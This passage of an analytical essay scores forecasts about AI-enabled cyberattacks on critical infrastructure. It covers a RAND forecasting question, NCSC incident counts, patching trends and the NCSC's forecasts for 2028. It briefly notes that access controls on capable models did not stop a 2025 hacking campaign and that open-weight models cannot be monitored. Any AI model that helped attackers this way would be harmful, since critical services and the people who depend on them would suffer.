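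Dean predicted much faster growth for 2027, with the task length rising from five hours in December 2026 to 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December. The doubling time falls from 4.6 months in 2026 to less than two months in early 2027 and about two weeks by the end of the year, because Dean assumed that AI would greatly accelerate AI research. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 did not depend on that acceleration, so their accuracy provides little support for the later ones.

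Other claims can't be checked yet, and some may never be. Dean expected China to steal a leading US company's model in early 2027. In a workshop poll, 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal such a model before 2030. The 78% is the share who agreed and shouldn't be read as the probability of theft, since anyone who thought the chance was above 50% could have agreed.

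### A question about disruption

RAND asked the public on its forecasting site whether, before 1 July 2026, a state would use AI in a cyberattack that significantly disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The question opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

A 4% forecast of an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0016, which is almost perfect. But the site took this final forecast just before the deadline, when little time remained for an attack, so the forecast is much weaker evidence of foresight than a 4% forecast made in December would be.

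The criteria for AI involvement were loose, so an attack that used AI only to write scam messages could count if a credible report called it "AI-enabled" or something similar. The other criteria were stricter. A recognised government body or security company had to link the attack to a state. The attack also had to disrupt essential services, for example by causing an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million, so spying alone didn't count.

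State attacks were common. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting UK critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. Over the previous year, it had traced three quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. If the same share applies, there were about 150 state incidents in one G20 country during most of the question's period. These incidents lacked serious disruption, public evidence of AI use, or both.

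The correct answer can therefore be "no" even if states did use AI to cause disruption. Suppose there were five disruptive state attacks in the period, each with a 60% chance of involving AI, and that investigators publicly reported AI use in one tenth of the attacks that involved it. There would be a 99% chance that at least one attack involved AI, but only a 27% chance of a "yes".

The question also covered only 19 listed countries, which did not include Poland. The UK and EU states blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people. The attack failed, and nothing in ABC News' account indicates that it involved AI, but even a successful AI-enabled attack there would not have counted.

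Other forecasts of harm are hard to compare with this one. Researchers can score the expert panel's forecast of cybercrime losses in 2026 once the FBI publishes the total, but that total doesn't separate out losses from attacks that used AI. The forecasts about AI-enabled worms depend on a condition that may never be met.

### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, jointly warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk within months rather than years (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026).

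Discovery of flaws did speed up. In November, Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers had in one month patched over a thousand in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Martin had reported the same pattern in September.

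A small rise in incidents would be hard to see. If incidents happen independently, two five-month totals of about 200 would typically differ by about 20 by chance, so the total would have to rise to roughly 240 before the increase stood out. "No matching rise" therefore rules out attacks growing as fast as the number of patches, but not a moderate increase.

One explanation is that attackers need time to obtain new models, build tools around them and plan operations. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, the first ones with Mythos Preview's abilities would have appeared only between August and November 2026. Even if attackers adopted them quickly, much of the effect would come after the officials' statements.

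Delay is a less convincing explanation for flaws that already have patches. A patch can help attackers work out what was wrong, and the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. If an organisation is always late installing 10% of its patches, a rise from 100 to 300 patches a month increases its known, open flaws from 10 to 30. Attackers should have been able to exploit some of these before the autumn.

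Restricted access could explain why the most capable models caused so little visible harm. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards against hacking requests. The campaign disclosed in 2025 shows that such controls don't stop every capable group, but they may delay harm by keeping most criminals away from the best models until open-weight ones catch up.

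Defenders were also using the same kind of models. In the UK government's Project DROMOS, AI found hundreds of possible security problems in live government systems, including critical ones. If defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers can't use it against organisations that install the patch.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, gives a reason to doubt that defenders can keep this up. Attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, which makes their task easier to automate. Defenders often have no clear measure of success, and a mistake can shut down the system they are protecting. This argument applies less to software makers searching for flaws, because they can test a fix before releasing it. AI may therefore protect well-maintained software while helping attackers against organisations that are slow to update.

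Poor detection probably hides some attacks, especially espionage, where intruders try to stay unnoticed. It also hides AI's role in attacks that victims detect. Anthropic could see how its customers used its model, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. By October 2025, half of the respondents in a survey of critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, but many victims would struggle to confirm that AI was used. Poor detection is a much weaker explanation for the lack of a surge in ransomware, because attackers have to contact their victims to demand payment.

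Attackers may also have had enough flaws to exploit already. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws the victim hasn't patched, although a patch exists. If these are enough, finding thousands of new flaws would help attackers little. AI would then increase attacks mainly by saving attackers' time, and the number of patches would predict the number of attacks poorly.

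Delay and restricted access together fit the timing best, because the models available to most attackers were months behind those that defenders could use. If so, ransomware attacks should increase during 2027 as attackers adopt stronger open-weight models. If they don't, better defence or a lack of demand for new flaws would become a more likely explanation. If attacks increase only against organisations that patch slowly, that would suggest AI-assisted defence works, but only for organisations that keep their systems up to date.

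### Forecasts to score in 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses the threat up to 2028. The NCSC's annual report made several forecasts for the same period. The table lists those forecasts, as described by ABC News, Martin and The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), and one that Horne gave in an earlier speech, as reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

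| Forecast | Probability | What scorers would need |
|---|---|---|
| A ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely | A definition of "AI-powered" and evidence from the malware |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | A number for "at scale" |
| AI increases the scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely | Comparable figures from before and after |
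| China and Russia routinely use AI in cyber operations | None reported | Reliable attribution and a meaning for "routinely" |
| AI does more to expand existing methods than to find new flaws | More likely than not | A way to compare the two effects |
| Defenders keep a "structural advantage" | None reported | A measure of advantage |

The ransomware forecast is the easiest to score, but its deadline is uncertain. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and The Straits Times reports it as within the next two years, which would end in November 2028. The news reports also differ on the probability. ABC News writes that the UK will "likely" face AI attacks on its infrastructure, which means 55–75% on the official scale. The Straits Times and Martin use the NCSC's phrase for the ransomware attack, "highly likely", which means 80–90%.

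Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't on the scale, so no outcome would clearly prove the warning wrong. The 200 incidents from early 2026 could serve as a baseline. A forecast that could be scored would give the probability that the NCSC manages more than, say, 300 comparable incidents between January and May 2027.

Even a precise question about AI-powered malware would need to allow for poor detection. If the chance of such an attack is 85%, and investigators would publicly confirm AI's role only half the time, the chance of a confirmed case is about 43%. If no case were confirmed by the deadline, scorers would not know whether the NCSC had been wrong about the attack or nobody had found evidence of AI's role.
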